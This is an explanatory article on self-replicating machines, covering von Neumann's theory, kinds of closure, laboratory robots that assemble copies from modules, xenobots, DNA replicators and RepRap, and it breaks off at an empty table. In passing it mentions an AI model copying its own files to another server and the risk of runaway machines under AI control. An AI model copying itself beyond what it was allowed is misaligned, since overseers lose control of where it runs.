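# Self-replicating machines: what has been built and the risks of AI-controlled robots that reproduce

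## What a self-replicating machine is

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or group of machines, that makes a working copy of itself. Living cells do something similar, and since the late 1940s mathematicians and engineers have tried to work out how an artificial system could too. Such machines are appealing because one can become two, then four, while the owner pays to design and build only the first. They are also a concern because a fault in the machine, or in an AI that controls it, could multiply along with the hardware.

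Nobody has yet built a machine that reproduces from raw materials without people. Laboratory robots have assembled copies of themselves, but only from modules that people supplied, which are ready-made building blocks, often with their own motor and electronics. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, prints many of its own plastic parts, but its owner buys the rest and assembles the new printer. Machines that could carry out the whole process, from mining rock to finishing a copy, exist only as designs, such as the lunar factory in *Advanced automation for space missions*, a 1980 NASA summer study. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of their history of the idea, Taylor and Dorin (2020) attribute the remaining obstacles to engineering and cost rather than theory, and expect significant progress over several decades. John von Neumann had largely settled the theory by 1949.

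### A machine in a stockroom

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who also helped design the first stored-program computers, imagined a reservoir in which large numbers of simple parts float, of about a dozen kinds. He asked whether someone could assemble those parts into a machine that would then build another exactly like itself. He answered yes in a talk of September 1948, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and again in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The logician Arthur Burks edited the lectures after von Neumann's death and published them in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

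The reservoir holds an unlimited supply of drifting parts. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) lists them: switches and delays for computing, "muscles" that move things, cutters, welders, girders, and sensors that recognise the other parts. The tape that carries the building instructions is also made from these parts. It is a zigzag chain of girders, in which an extra girder sticking out at a corner means "one" and a bare corner means "zero".

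Besides the tape, the machine has three units. The constructor, A, reads a description and builds whatever it specifies, picking parts out of the reservoir. A can build any machine that someone can describe in terms of the standard parts, itself included, which makes it a universal constructor. The copier, B, duplicates a tape regardless of what is on it. The controller, C, switches A and B on in turn. Write φ(X) for the tape that describes a machine X. With φ(X) loaded, the 1948 version runs as follows:

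1. C starts A, and A builds X.
2. C starts B, which copies φ(X) and puts the copy into X.
3. C cuts X loose.

So far the machine has only built something else. Von Neumann then chose A + B + C, the machine minus its tape, as the X to build:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → two of (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

Parent and offspring each have a body and a tape, and both can go on reproducing. This is not circular, because von Neumann defined all three units for an arbitrary X before he put the machine itself in X's place. In the 1949 lecture he changed the order, so that the copier B copies the tape first and the constructor A uses up a copy as it builds. B then has to make three copies, a detail Burks dealt with in an editorial note. If B made only two, A would destroy one and the offspring would leave with the other, so the parent could never reproduce again.

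The machine must both carry out the description and copy it. If it only carried out the description, its offspring would have a complete body but no tape. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) explains that the offspring could not reproduce until somebody brought it a new description. Including a description of the tape on the tape itself would not solve this, because that description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

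Von Neumann quantified this difficulty in a later model, from 1952–53, in which the machine is a pattern of cells on an endless chequerboard. For a machine that fills a rectangle α cells wide and β cells high, his coding needs one number for each cell, six more for position and size, and a punctuation mark after every number, which takes at least 2αβ + 12 cells of tape. A machine of 100 cells would need at least 212 cells for its own plan, so the plan cannot fit inside the machine. He solved this by attaching the tape to the outside, leaving it out of the description, and having B copy it without interpreting it. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, compare the result to a Lego kit that can both follow and copy its own instruction manual, which is also built from Lego. Von Neumann had already compared the tape to a gene and B's copying to the duplication of genetic material, five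 years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

A machine might instead reproduce without a tape, by inspecting its own body. In the 1970s Richard Laing showed that a simple automaton could do this, as Taylor and Dorin recount in *More Recent Developments*. Von Neumann had thought it would probably fail because probing a live machine could set off its parts and change what was being examined. He suspected that logical paradoxes lay behind this practical trouble. A robot whose designers already have its drawings on file has little need to inspect itself, and using a tape is easier.

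The stockroom model shows that self-replication involves no contradiction, but it offers very little guidance on how to do it with steel and copper. Von Neumann left out fuel, wear and repair, and he assumed a supply of finished parts. He said that with this last assumption he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann proposed that a machine can build something as complex as itself, or more complex, only if it has the right organisation and at least some minimum number of parts. He used this threshold to explain why machine tools seem to make only things simpler than themselves, as a lathe does when it turns bolts, while organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complex ones.

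His construction shows that machines above the threshold are possible in principle, but not where the threshold lies. In 1949 von Neumann guessed "in the millions" of parts, but conceded that he had no good estimate and no proper definition of complexity. His own chequerboard machine later took up roughly 200,000 cells, including its tape, according to Taylor and Dorin, and other researchers have since found far simpler patterns that copy themselves. Most of the size of von Neumann's design comes from its ability to build anything. A critic whom Freitas and Merkle quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* called that ability "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to replicate.

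The count also depends on what one calls a part. Von Neumann warned that with parts that are too large and too capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". A robot that snaps four modules together to make another four-module robot uses far fewer than millions of parts, but the complexity is still there, in the motor and computer that an outside factory built into each module.

### Four kinds of closure

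Engineers therefore ask how much of what a system needs for replication it can supply itself, a share they call closure. Freitas and Merkle's (2004) book, the standard survey of physical replicators up to that date, describes several kinds of closure, four of which matter here. A system has parts closure if it can make every component it contains. It has materials closure if it can gather and refine all its raw materials from its surroundings. It has energy closure if it generates enough power, in the right forms, for its own construction. It has control closure, which is close to what Freitas and Merkle call information closure, if it directs its own replication without human decisions or labour.

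Suppose an industrial robot arm assembles a second working arm from a complete kit. Parts closure and materials closure are both zero, because the first arm only put together what it was given. Its energy comes from a wall socket. Control is harder to judge, probably even from a video of the demonstration. If the arm completes the assembly alone and then loads its own program into the new controller, it directs its own replication, at least for as long as the kit lasts. If a technician copies the program, a human is doing the job of von Neumann's unit B. In either case, someone has to lay out another kit before the second arm can build a third.

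Adding equipment raises parts closure more slowly than one might expect. With a 3D printer for its links and a lathe for its bolts, the arm can make more of its own components, but the system then has to copy the printer and lathe too, including the printer's nozzle and the lathe's bearings. The NASA team of 1980 ran into this problem, in which each machine that fills one gap in production may create others.

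Vitamin parts are components that the system cannot make and that someone must supply. They are named after vitamin C, which humans have to eat although most other vertebrates make their own. Computer chips top nearly everyone's list of vitamin parts, because making a few ounces of them takes tons of equipment. High but incomplete closure can still be very useful. At 96 per cent closure by weight, outsiders supply only 4 kilograms in every 100.

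A system with full closure still takes in ore and sunlight from outside, but it collects them itself. A factory can also have closure in making a product without being able to replicate itself. Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, made its own steel, glass and tyres from materials from Ford's own mines and plantations, but it produced cars and never built a copy of itself.

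One argument that full closure is possible, which Freitas and Merkle take from a writer named Friedman, is that the factories of the United States can together make everything that goes into a factory, so as a set they can reproduce. Critics reply that this set includes human workers, whom factories can't make. Freitas and Merkle answer that a system that produces all of its own structure is self-replicating whether or not people direct it. That seems right for parts and materials, but it doesn't show that control closure is possible. Control closure matters most for the risk of runaway machines, because an economy that needs human workers stops growing when they stop working.

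### How much the surroundings do

In a 1967 article, Konrad Zuse, the German engineer who built one of the first programmable computers, used the term *Rahmen*, or frame, for the environment in which a replicating system is viable, including everything it depends on but doesn't supply itself. A Rahmen can include raw materials, energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts. The simpler the Rahmen a machine needs, the more autonomous it is.

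A machine's Rahmen, in Zuse's sense, is everything outside it that it needs to copy itself. For the robot arm at its bench, that includes the kit of parts and the wall socket, as well as the motor factory, chip plant and mines needed to make the parts. A bacterium needs only warm broth. Both replicate, and Zuse saw the difference between them as one of degree. Von Neumann's machine also has a Rahmen, the imaginary stockroom that supplies its parts. Taylor and Dorin go further, arguing that no system is truly self-reproducing because copying always requires both a suitable structure and a suitable environment.

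Zuse wanted to standardise parts so that the Rahmen had fewer kinds to supply. He was content to leave control outside the machine, though he saw that people might then ask whether it still replicated itself. He began building an assembly machine on these lines, the SRS72, but abandoned it in 1974, apparently before it worked.

Taylor and Dorin describe a trade-off in *The Next Evolution*. A machine that relies on its surroundings for most of the work of reproduction can be simple, but it can reproduce only where those surroundings exist. A machine that does more of the work itself can reproduce in more places, but it has to be more complex. Von Neumann's threshold therefore depends on the Rahmen. The trade-off also affects safety, because a robot that needs a supply of modules for each copy stops reproducing when the supply ends.

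### Replicators that copy, evolve or manufacture

Taylor and Dorin also sort replicators by what their designers want from them. A standard-replicator makes only faithful copies of itself. An evo-replicator passes heritable changes to its offspring, so natural selection can act on them. A maker-replicator also produces other goods, such as solar panels or mining equipment.

Von Neumann's scheme covers all three with small changes to the tape. If the tape also describes some useful product F, so that it reads φ(A + B + C + F), the machine builds F every time it reproduces, which makes it a maker-replicator. An accidental change to the description of A, B or C will usually make the offspring sterile. If the change is in the description of F, the offspring can still reproduce, but it and its descendants build a changed product.

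People who work on maker-replicators generally see this kind of inheritance as a hazard that designs should prevent, while people who work on evo-replicators want as much of it as possible. According to Taylor and Dorin, physical projects have mostly aimed at making things, and software projects have mostly aimed at evolution.

### Software, self-repair and the Pentagon's Replicator

Software that copies itself is common. Freitas and Merkle cite the tens of thousands of kinds of computer virus as proof that an artificial system can run its own replication without human direction. But a virus has an enormous Rahmen, the surrounding system it needs in order to replicate. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even copying a file requires an operating system to carry out the copy command.

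Recent software designs follow von Neumann closely. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes a machine for AI agents with a self-description, a constructor, a copier and a controller. A large language model writes new capabilities, which the machine's descendants inherit. The offspring are still code running on a host computer. Similarly, an AI model that copies its files to another server creates a second copy of itself but no new computer. Physical replication produces new hardware, so every copy requires matter, energy and time.

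Some robots can repair or rearrange themselves, but Freitas and Merkle point out that a machine able to maintain and repair itself may or may not be able to replicate. Howard (2026), in *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you*, reports on Northwestern University's "legged metamachines", whose ball-shaped modules each hold a motor, a battery and a computer. When a researcher cuts off a limb, the machine finds another way to move, but it does not grow a new limb or build a second machine.

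In August 2023 the US Department of Defense announced Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of cheap autonomous drones and field them within two years. Despite the programme's potentially confusing name, the drones are built by manufacturers in the ordinary way and do not build anything themselves.

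## Robots that assemble copies from ready-made modules

Laboratories have demonstrated assembly with physical machines more often than any other step of replication. In every demonstration, people supply finished parts and the machine joins them into a copy, so parts closure and materials closure stay near zero. The machines differ mainly in how much an outside factory has already built into each part and in what people do during assembly.

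### Shaken blocks, painted tracks and stacked cubes

In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made objects that copied themselves without a motor or program. They cut shapes from plywood, put a "seed" in a sack of loose ones and shook it, and some of the loose shapes clicked together into the form of the seed, according to the Financial Times' *Can we make robots that eat other robots?* The outlines of the blocks served as the instructions, and the person shaking the sack supplied the energy. Bray and Groß (2023), in *Recent Developments in Self-Assembling Multi-Robot Systems*, count such blocks among the earliest engineered systems that assemble only when something outside moves them.

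Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, did something similar with a model railway at about the same time. A short train on a siding threw the track switches when the right cars came past, until a second train of the same kind was complete.

Later groups put magnets and then electronics into the blocks, as Taylor and Dorin describe in *More Recent Developments*. Some still relied on parts arriving at random. *Machines making other machines* (2005) reports that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how a machine can replicate correctly under these conditions.

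A team at Johns Hopkins University removed the randomness altogether. *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system* (Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian, 2003) presented what the team believed was the first fully autonomous robot to replicate. Jackrit Suthakorn built it under Gregory Chirikjian, an engineering professor, with help from Andrew Cushing, a local high-school student. Freitas and Merkle describe the project in detail but name no sponsor. The long-term aim was to use such robots in space. Suthakorn hoped later versions could use local resources, and in 2004 Chirikjian wrote a report on self-replicating lunar factories for NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts.

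The robot was a small vehicle in four parts: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. It drove along blue lines painted on a surface of 2 by 3 metres. Before each run, people laid out the four parts of the copy, with the controller on a silver spot where the robot would assemble them. The robot then worked alone. It followed a line to the right tread, closed its gripper, turned until a sensor found the next line, and drove to the silver spot, where it released the tread and pushed it into place. Magnets and shaped blocks aligned the pieces. It fetched the left tread and the gripper in the same way, then drove back to its starting point. Twenty seconds after the last part was in place, the copy switched itself on and drove off to begin a copy of its own.

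One cycle took 135 seconds. Suthakorn ran more than 20 trials and saw slight grasping errors in a few of them, when someone had misplaced a part. He also reported that all the copies could complete the same process, which satisfied the "fertility test" that the 1980 NASA team had recommended for such a demonstration.

The robot made only three joins per copy. It never handled the most complicated component, the new controller, which was already on the assembly spot with its program inside. In von Neumann's terms, the robot was a very limited constructor with no copier. Suthakorn called the replication of the controller the "missing part" of the field. In *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection*, Suthakorn and Chirikjian pointed out that nobody had built von Neumann's universal constructor as a robot. They worked instead on copying a control circuit by inspecting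 it, the tapeless method that Laing had shown in a simple automaton.

The laboratory also tried to simplify the supplied parts, which matters more than speed given von Neumann's warning about parts that are too capable. In *Robotic self-replication*, Lee and Chirikjian (2007) had a robot assemble six subsystems into an exact working replica in surroundings they had only partly prepared. They argued that self-replicating robots should consist of many simple parts rather than a few complex modules. In *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control*, Eno, Mace and colleagues (2007) went further by leaving out the microprocessor. This removes one vitamin part, although somebody still has to supply the motors.

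Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University took the opposite approach and fully equipped every module. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues, *Nature*, 2005) describes robots built from cubes about ten centimetres on a side. A diagonal cut divides each cube into two halves that swivel against each other, and electromagnets on the faces grip or release neighbouring cubes. Lipson told AFP (*Self-Reproducing Robots Set To Push Boundaries Of Space*, 2005) that NASA helped fund the work because it wanted systems that could repair themselves on missions such as a trip to Mars.

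A stack of four cubes bends over and sets its top cube on the table. It then bends to one side, picks up a new cube from a "feeding station", puts it on top of the first, and continues adding cubes this way. Cornell's release, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), explains that the original robot can't reach over another stack of its own height, so the new robot has to help build itself by standing up. The process took about two and a half minutes. Zykov and colleagues reported that it ran without human intervention except for refilling the two feeding stations. Power came through contacts in the table. Lipson told Live Science (*New Robots Clone Themselves*) that larger robots were possible in principle, but that using more cubes posed practical difficulties.

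Each cube contains the complete program for replication, so the robot never copies any instructions. Four supplied cubes include four motors, four computers and four finished copies of the program. Lipson acknowledged this dependence on supplied parts. He regards self-replication as a continuum, much as Zuse did, and observes that rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space.

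Two years later his group searched for flat robots that could copy themselves by picking up nearby modules and dropping them into place. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that generates designs, varies them and keeps the best, and found three such robots.

### MIT's robot, which solders its own joints

BILL-E, an earlier modular robot from MIT, could not reproduce because its magnetic joints, though quick to connect, were too weak. In *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2024), Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld of MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms replaced the magnetic joints with solder. The paper names no funder. They are interested in construction, where a robot that carries one block at a time across a large structure spends much of its time travelling, so they want a system that can build extra robots, or bigger ones, when a job needs them.

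Their robot is a chain of eight modules: two grippers, two wrist joints and four elbow joints. It can grip a structure, walk over it and move blocks. Each module combines an off-the-shelf servo motor and 3D-printed fittings with a "voxel", a hollow block made of six circuit boards that passes power and data along the chain. The researchers make the modules in advance.

Exposed pads on the modules' faces carry solder with a low melting point. When two modules meet, resistors on the back of one circuit board heat the pads until the solder flows, and then the joint cools, which takes about six minutes in all. Resistors on both sides would speed this up, but the team left one set out to save components. Six minutes is very slow for this field. Bray and Groß list connection times for recent modular robots ranging from 0.08 seconds, for one with switchable magnets, to 195 seconds, for one that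 melts a polymer.

To make a copy, the team and the robot go through these steps:

1. A person puts a module at the feed point. The robot, standing on a build plate, swings round, grips the module and sets it down. This first module must contain the main controller of the new robot.
2. A person wires up power for the new robot.
3. The person feeds in more modules one at a time, and the builder stacks them. After each module arrives, the unfinished robot heats the solder and so makes its own joint.
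4. Once the next position is out of the builder's reach, the unfinished robot bends to bring it closer, then moves out of the way while the builder fetches another module.
5. The builder lays the seventh module on the plate, and the unfinished robot reaches over and attaches itself to it. The builder then places the eighth, and the last joint completes the copy.

Eight modules in a chain need seven joints, so the soldering alone should take about 42 minutes. Smith and colleagues give no total time. Cornell's cubes replicated in a small fraction of those 42 minutes, but they could do nothing else. The two MIT robots went on to build a small beam sticking out from the build plate. One passed blocks to the other, which placed them and then walked out to the end. The beam held but visibly sagged under the robot's weight. Building the beam makes the MIT machine a modest example of a maker-replicator.

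A central computer plans all the robots' movements beforehand and sends them over Wi-Fi. When the team walked a robot back and forth along a beam, 7.1 per cent of the attempts failed, mainly because the robot could not detect that a step had gone wrong. If each step fails independently at that rate, a robot has slightly less than an even chance of taking ten steps in a row without a fault. Copying needs little walking, because the builder stays near the feed point. But a swarm spread over a large structure would walk constantly, so the failure rate would have to fall before the robots could do the work that Smith and colleagues have in mind. The team did not have the second robot build a third.

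### Columbia's rods and triangles

Lipson now runs the Creative Machines Lab at Columbia University, where the work has moved away from fixed feeding stations. In *Robot Metabolism* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues set out to build robots that grow by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots. They allow such a robot active help only from other robots made of the same components, and supplies only of energy and more of those components. According to Columbia Engineering's *Robot Metabolism*, the US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the work. Lipson's practical argument there is that people are handing more and more work to robots and will not be able to maintain them all.

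The module is a rod 28 centimetres long that can extend to 43. A magnet at each end turns freely in its holder, so rods can connect from a wide range of angles without careful alignment. Each rod costs more than $200 in materials. A single rod can only crawl forwards and backwards.

A person at a keyboard controlled the rods throughout, sometimes by triggering a pre-programmed sequence. Six loose rods formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against a weighted cardboard cylinder and folded up into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh rod and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. Folding was the hard part, and the team kept adjusting the course over 37 attempts while the operator learned the controls. After the final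 adjustment, the operator first succeeded on the sixth try.

Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each in which the rods received random commands instead of an operator's. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of the runs, helped by starting positions that the team had chosen to match the physical experiment. The tetrahedron never appeared. The team concludes that more runs would have produced one, and that the rods could therefore "grow" even if they moved at random. The operator's success shows that the rods can form a tetrahedron, but not how often they would do so by chance. Its absence from all 2,000 runs suggests a rate below about one run in 670, even for folding a single body from rods that start close together.

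In the experiment closest to replication, a finished robot helped make another. The seven-rod robot stood on a raised, slotted platform while a triangle and a star crawled underneath and joined at one corner. The robot lowered its walking stick through the slot, caught that corner and lifted it. The two free ends of the star then shuffled across to the other corners of the triangle. After about ten minutes, the new tetrahedron dropped free and crawled away. The team tried various set-ups over 61 trials, and three of the ten attempts after the last change produced a tetrahedron. Common causes of failure were operator error, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections.

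Strictly speaking, this isn't replication, because the helper has seven rods and the robot it helps form has six. The new tetrahedron would have to find a walking stick before it could do the same for another pair. A tetrahedron had already picked up a loose rod in the earlier experiment, but the team did not run the two procedures as one cycle.

In October 2026 the same laboratory reported robots that produce copies fully matching the original. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a module with two triangular segments, two motorised joints between them, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets at both ends. Three modules make a robot called a trilobite, and five make one called a seal. The laboratory itself supported the work.

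A human operator watches the parent robot and the spare modules scattered around it, and steers the parent from a web page with three commands, which are step forward, turn left and turn right. When the parent touches a spare module, their magnets engage. The modules have no sensor to confirm the connection, so the operator checks it by eye. Once the parent has collected enough spares, they fold from a flat chain into a second body, still attached to the first. The operator then starts a pre-programmed sequence in which the two bodies move against each other until the magnets between them separate.

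With O for the parent's original modules, E for the spares from the environment and R( ) for a connected robot, Zhang and colleagues write this as:

R(O) + E → R(O ∪ E) → R(O) + R(E)

They call it budding because the parent keeps all its own modules. They measure this by counting the original modules still in the parent, adding the new modules in the offspring, and dividing by the total number of modules in both robots. Their robots score 1 on this index. Cornell's stack gave its own top cube to its offspring, so it would score 6/8, or 0.75, if no other cubes changed places. The index describes how a robot reproduces but doesn't measure how well it does so.

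The trilobite and the seal each produced one copy. The operator drove the new seal through a few turns to show that it worked. Nobody has tested whether either offspring can collect modules and make another copy, although each has the same hardware as its parent. Zhang and colleagues do not report how long the process took, and they call the results preliminary. They next plan to replace the operator with sensors and software, repeat the demonstration many times, and try to produce a second generation.

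### Replication from living cells

In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues found that clusters of frog cells can also build copies by pushing loose parts together. They took stem cells from day-old embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, and left them in a mild salt solution. Over five days the cells stuck together into balls of about 3,000 and grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that make the balls swim. The balls live for 10 to 14 days on the energy stored in the egg.

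News reports call these "xenobots." The researchers disagree on what the word means. *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, includes a table of their separate definitions. Blackiston avoids the term.

To make copies, the team put 12 balls among about 60,000 loose stem cells in a dish six centimetres wide and left them for 20 hours. As the balls swim, they push some of the loose cells into piles. A pile of at least 50 cells can stick together, become round and, over about five days, grow cilia and start to swim. Without the parent balls, no offspring formed at any cell density the team tried, so the swimming matters.

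Each round takes about a week and a lot of human work. People separate the offspring from the parents, move them to a clean dish, wash away loose cells and wait for them to mature. Then they put the 12 largest among fresh cells, which they prepare by taking apart tissue from frog embryos.

In four out of five trials the line ended after one generation of offspring, and in the fifth it ended after two. The offspring became fewer and smaller each time, until the piles were too small to turn into swimmers. Parents therefore left, on average, fewer than one offspring able to reproduce, which is too few for a line to last. Offspring were hardly any bigger when the team tripled the density of loose cells.

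The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to look for a better shape for the first parents. The program starts with 16 random shapes and simulates a swarm of nine bodies for each. It scores every shape, discards poor performers and replaces them with altered copies of better ones. The score is

f = s/p + g

where g is the number of generations that the swarm achieves, s is the size of its largest final pile, and p is the size that a pile needs to become an organism. Few random shapes manage even one generation, so the fraction s/p lets the program tell a near miss from a hopeless design.

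The best shape that the team could also make by hand was a C. In a University of Vermont release, Kriegman said it "resembled Pac-Man". Loose cells collect in the C's mouth, and it pushes them into larger piles. Blackiston carved the parents one by one with forceps and a fine hot wire. Three trials with these parents produced two, three and four generations, and the first trial stopped early because of a fungal infection. The average rose from 1.2 generations to 3, though from very few trials.

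The offspring of the C-shaped parents were ordinary balls, because clumps of frog cells round up by themselves whatever the shape of the parent. The AI's design therefore affected only the first round of reproduction, by making the first offspring larger. Across all eight trials, the size of the first offspring correlated closely with the number of generations that followed (0.93). Later generations still shrank until the line died out, but this took longer.

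Whether this is a machine copying itself depends on how one counts the parts. Kriegman and colleagues say that nothing in the xenobots clearly corresponds to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller or blueprint. Loose cells will form a swimming ball if enough of them are left in contact, so the parents only gather them. Like Cornell's cubes, each cell already contains what it needs to function in the finished body.

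The team also simulated a task such replicators might do. The swarm knocked bits of wire into place in tiny unfinished circuits while it reproduced, and the number of lamps that came on grew roughly with the square of time. This growth requires a growing supply of stem cells. The team argues that these are easier to get than mined materials, since a female frog can produce thousands of eggs a day and frogs also breed. That is true, but the xenobots therefore depend on a living animal and on people to take its embryos apart.

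Replicators made of DNA have gone through many more generations. A group at New York University that included the chemist Nadrian Seeman and the physicist Paul Chaikin made flat rafts of folded DNA that serve as templates. Loose pieces line up on an existing raft, ultraviolet light bonds them to each other, and heat separates the copy from the original. In 2017 the group reported more than seven million copies after 24 cycles. In 2023 it described a DNA robot about 100 nanometres across that grips parts, positions them for joining, and can copy its own three-dimensional structure. The copying cannot continue without the researchers, who supply the DNA pieces and change the temperature and light to drive every cycle.

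### How far the field has come since 2003

| System | What people supplied | What people did during copying | Copies and generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose blocks, 1950s | Plywood shapes and a seed | Shook the container | Copies of the seed |
| Johns Hopkins, 2003 | Four subsystems, including a programmed controller, and a painted track | Nothing, after laying out the parts | Over 20 trials; copies could make copies |
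| Cornell cubes, 2005 | Cubes with motor, computer and full program, and a powered table | Refilled two feeding stations | One copy shown |
| Johns Hopkins, 2007 (Lee and Chirikjian) | Six simpler subsystems in a partly prepared area | Set out the parts beforehand | One exact working copy |
| DNA rafts, 2017 | Folded DNA pieces | Changed temperature and light in every cycle | Over seven million copies in 24 cycles |
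| Xenobots, 2021 | About 60,000 loose frog cells per dish | Sorted and moved the offspring, added new cells | One or two generations; two to four with AI-designed founders |
| MIT, 2024 | Eight modules with motors and electronics | Fed in each module, wired up power | One copy; no third robot |
| Columbia rods, 2025 | Rods with motors, battery and magnets | Steered the rods by keyboard | Three tetrahedra in ten attempts, each one rod short of a full copy |
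| Columbia trilobite and seal, 2026 | Three or five modules with motors, battery and microcontroller | Steered the parent to each module | One copy of each; second generation untested |

Electromechanical robots have made no clear progress since 2003 in how many generations they can produce without human help. Suthakorn's vehicle ran by itself and its copies could also replicate, while the newest robots in the table need a human operator and have produced one copy each. The comparison is a bit unfair to the newer robots, because painted lines guided the Johns Hopkins robot to every part, which is much of what the operator does at Columbia. Zhang and colleagues scattered their modules on an open floor, which is a harder problem, and they have solved the mechanical half of it.

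The robots' mechanical abilities have improved more clearly. The joints in MIT's robots hold well enough for the copy to do construction work, and Columbia's modules, all of one type, can form two different bodies. But neither group has moved towards simpler parts, as the Johns Hopkins laboratory did. Their modules contain motors and microcontrollers, much as Cornell's cubes did in 2005, and none of these robots has yet made a module.

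Specialists outside the Columbia group are unimpressed so far. In 2000 Mark Yim, who runs the modular robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, set out three promises for such robots: versatility, affordability and reliability. In 2026 he told the Financial Times that "they can't do anything, they're super expensive and they break all the time." Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, sees merit in reproductive robots as a futuristic idea but finds the demonstrations "very simple as compared to the promise".

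Yim thinks the bottleneck is now hardware rather than computation. The Columbia robots only partly support his view, since they still lack the software and sensors to find a module and dock with it. Given the recent progress in AI, robots may well gain this ability before the hardware improves enough. A robot with this ability would replicate without a driver until it ran out of modules, and then someone would have to order more motors, batteries and chips.

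## Machines that make their own parts

To make its own motors, batteries and chips, a robot would need the tools that make them, and it would have to copy those tools too. Each new tool may contain parts that require still more tools, so the list of things to make keeps growing until the tools on it can make everything on it.

The computer scientist Michael Arbib called this the "fixed point problem of components" in a 1969 review, which Taylor and Dorin describe in *More Recent Developments*. A fixed point is a value that a function leaves unchanged, so that f(x) = x. Here x is a list of parts, and f(x) is the same list plus every part of every tool needed to make them. Suppose the list for a small 3D printer starts with a plastic bracket, a steel rod, a motor coil and a chip:

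1. The printer can make the bracket, which adds nothing to the list.
2. The rod needs a lathe, which adds a cutting bit and ball bearings.
3. The bearings need a grinder and a hardening furnace, which add a grinding wheel and heating elements.
4. The coil needs a winder. If an engineer can build the winder from parts already on the list, it adds nothing.
5. The chip needs a chip factory, which adds thousands of parts.

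The system reaches parts closure when no tool adds anything new, but it may still not work. Freitas and Merkle explain that the 1980 NASA team also asked whether a factory could make enough of each part, and make it fast enough. A workshop that can make every piece of a lathe still fails if its lathe wears out before the second one is ready. Freitas and Merkle compare meeting all these demands at once to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters, where changing "twelve" to "thirteen" alters the totals the sentence reports.

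Von Neumann's universal constructor doesn't avoid this problem. The critic whom Freitas and Merkle quote on universal construction also points out that a "universal" constructor may not be able to build itself, so someone has to check whether it can. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin regard the problem as unsolved for physical machines in general, though they see 3D printing as a step in the right direction.

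### RepRap, the printer that prints its brackets

Adrian Bowyer, a senior lecturer in mechanical engineering at the University of Bath, started RepRap in 2005 with money from a British public funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The name is short for "replicating rapid prototyper". Bowyer wanted people anywhere to be able to make everyday goods cheaply at home. He released the designs under a free licence so that owners could improve the machine and share their changes. He hoped that the printers would evolve and multiply exponentially.

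A RepRap builds an object in layers by squeezing melted plastic filament through a nozzle while motors move the nozzle and the print bed. In September 2006 a prototype printed a copy of one of its own parts, and the team replaced the original, made on a commercial printer, with the copy. On 29 May 2008 the first full design, Darwin, finished making a complete set of its own printed parts. The machine built from them made a part of its own, a belt tensioner, a couple of hours later.

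The printed parts made up 48 per cent of Darwin's parts, not counting fasteners. People bought everything else, including the motors, control electronics, sensors and the threaded steel rods that stiffened the frame. People, including Vik Olliver, the project's first volunteer, also put the child machine together. Every RepRap since has needed the same help, because the printer cannot pick up the parts it prints.

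By September 2008, at least 100 copies of the RepRap existed in several countries, and over the next few years they spread widely among hobbyists and engineers. Nobody has a reliable total, since anyone can download the files and build a printer without telling the project. Some owners have also built machines that turn milk jugs and shampoo bottles into filament, which supplies a little of the printers' raw material.

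In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Alex Ellery wrote that a RepRap would still have to make its own rods, joints, motors, electronics and sensors. To assemble a copy, it would also need a motorised wrist in place of the nozzle. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa who wants to build self-replicating machines on the Moon, thinks the only route to closure is to reduce the variety of materials, parts and processes.

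Companies that sold RepRap's descendants had little reason to follow this route, and RepRap's progress toward self-replication stalled even though it succeeded as a product. A printer lays down material one line at a time, which Ellery says has kept 3D printing largely to prototypes. A mould can turn out a plastic bracket in seconds, and a metal frame is stiffer than a printed one. Most customers presumably wanted a cheap, accurate printer and had no plans to print a second one. RepRapPro, one of the project's own commercial arms, closed its British business in January 2016 because the market for low-cost printers had become too crowded.

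In contrast, a hobbyist known as RevarBat designed RepRap Snappy so that printed parts make up 73 per cent of its volume. Snappy uses printed toothed racks and gears instead of belts to move its axes. Printed pieces snap together into larger ones, so the printer can make a frame bigger than its own print bed and needs fewer screws. The remaining 27 per cent is the motors, the electronics, a glass build plate and a single ball bearing. Printing one set of parts takes around 150 hours.

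### Why the percentages don't compare

It is tempting to read Darwin's 48 per cent and Snappy's 73 per cent as progress from about half to about three-quarters. But the Darwin figure counts parts and the Snappy figure measures volume. An invented but fairly realistic parts list for a small printer shows how much this matters:

| Parts | Number | Mass (g) | Volume (cm³) | Cost ($) |
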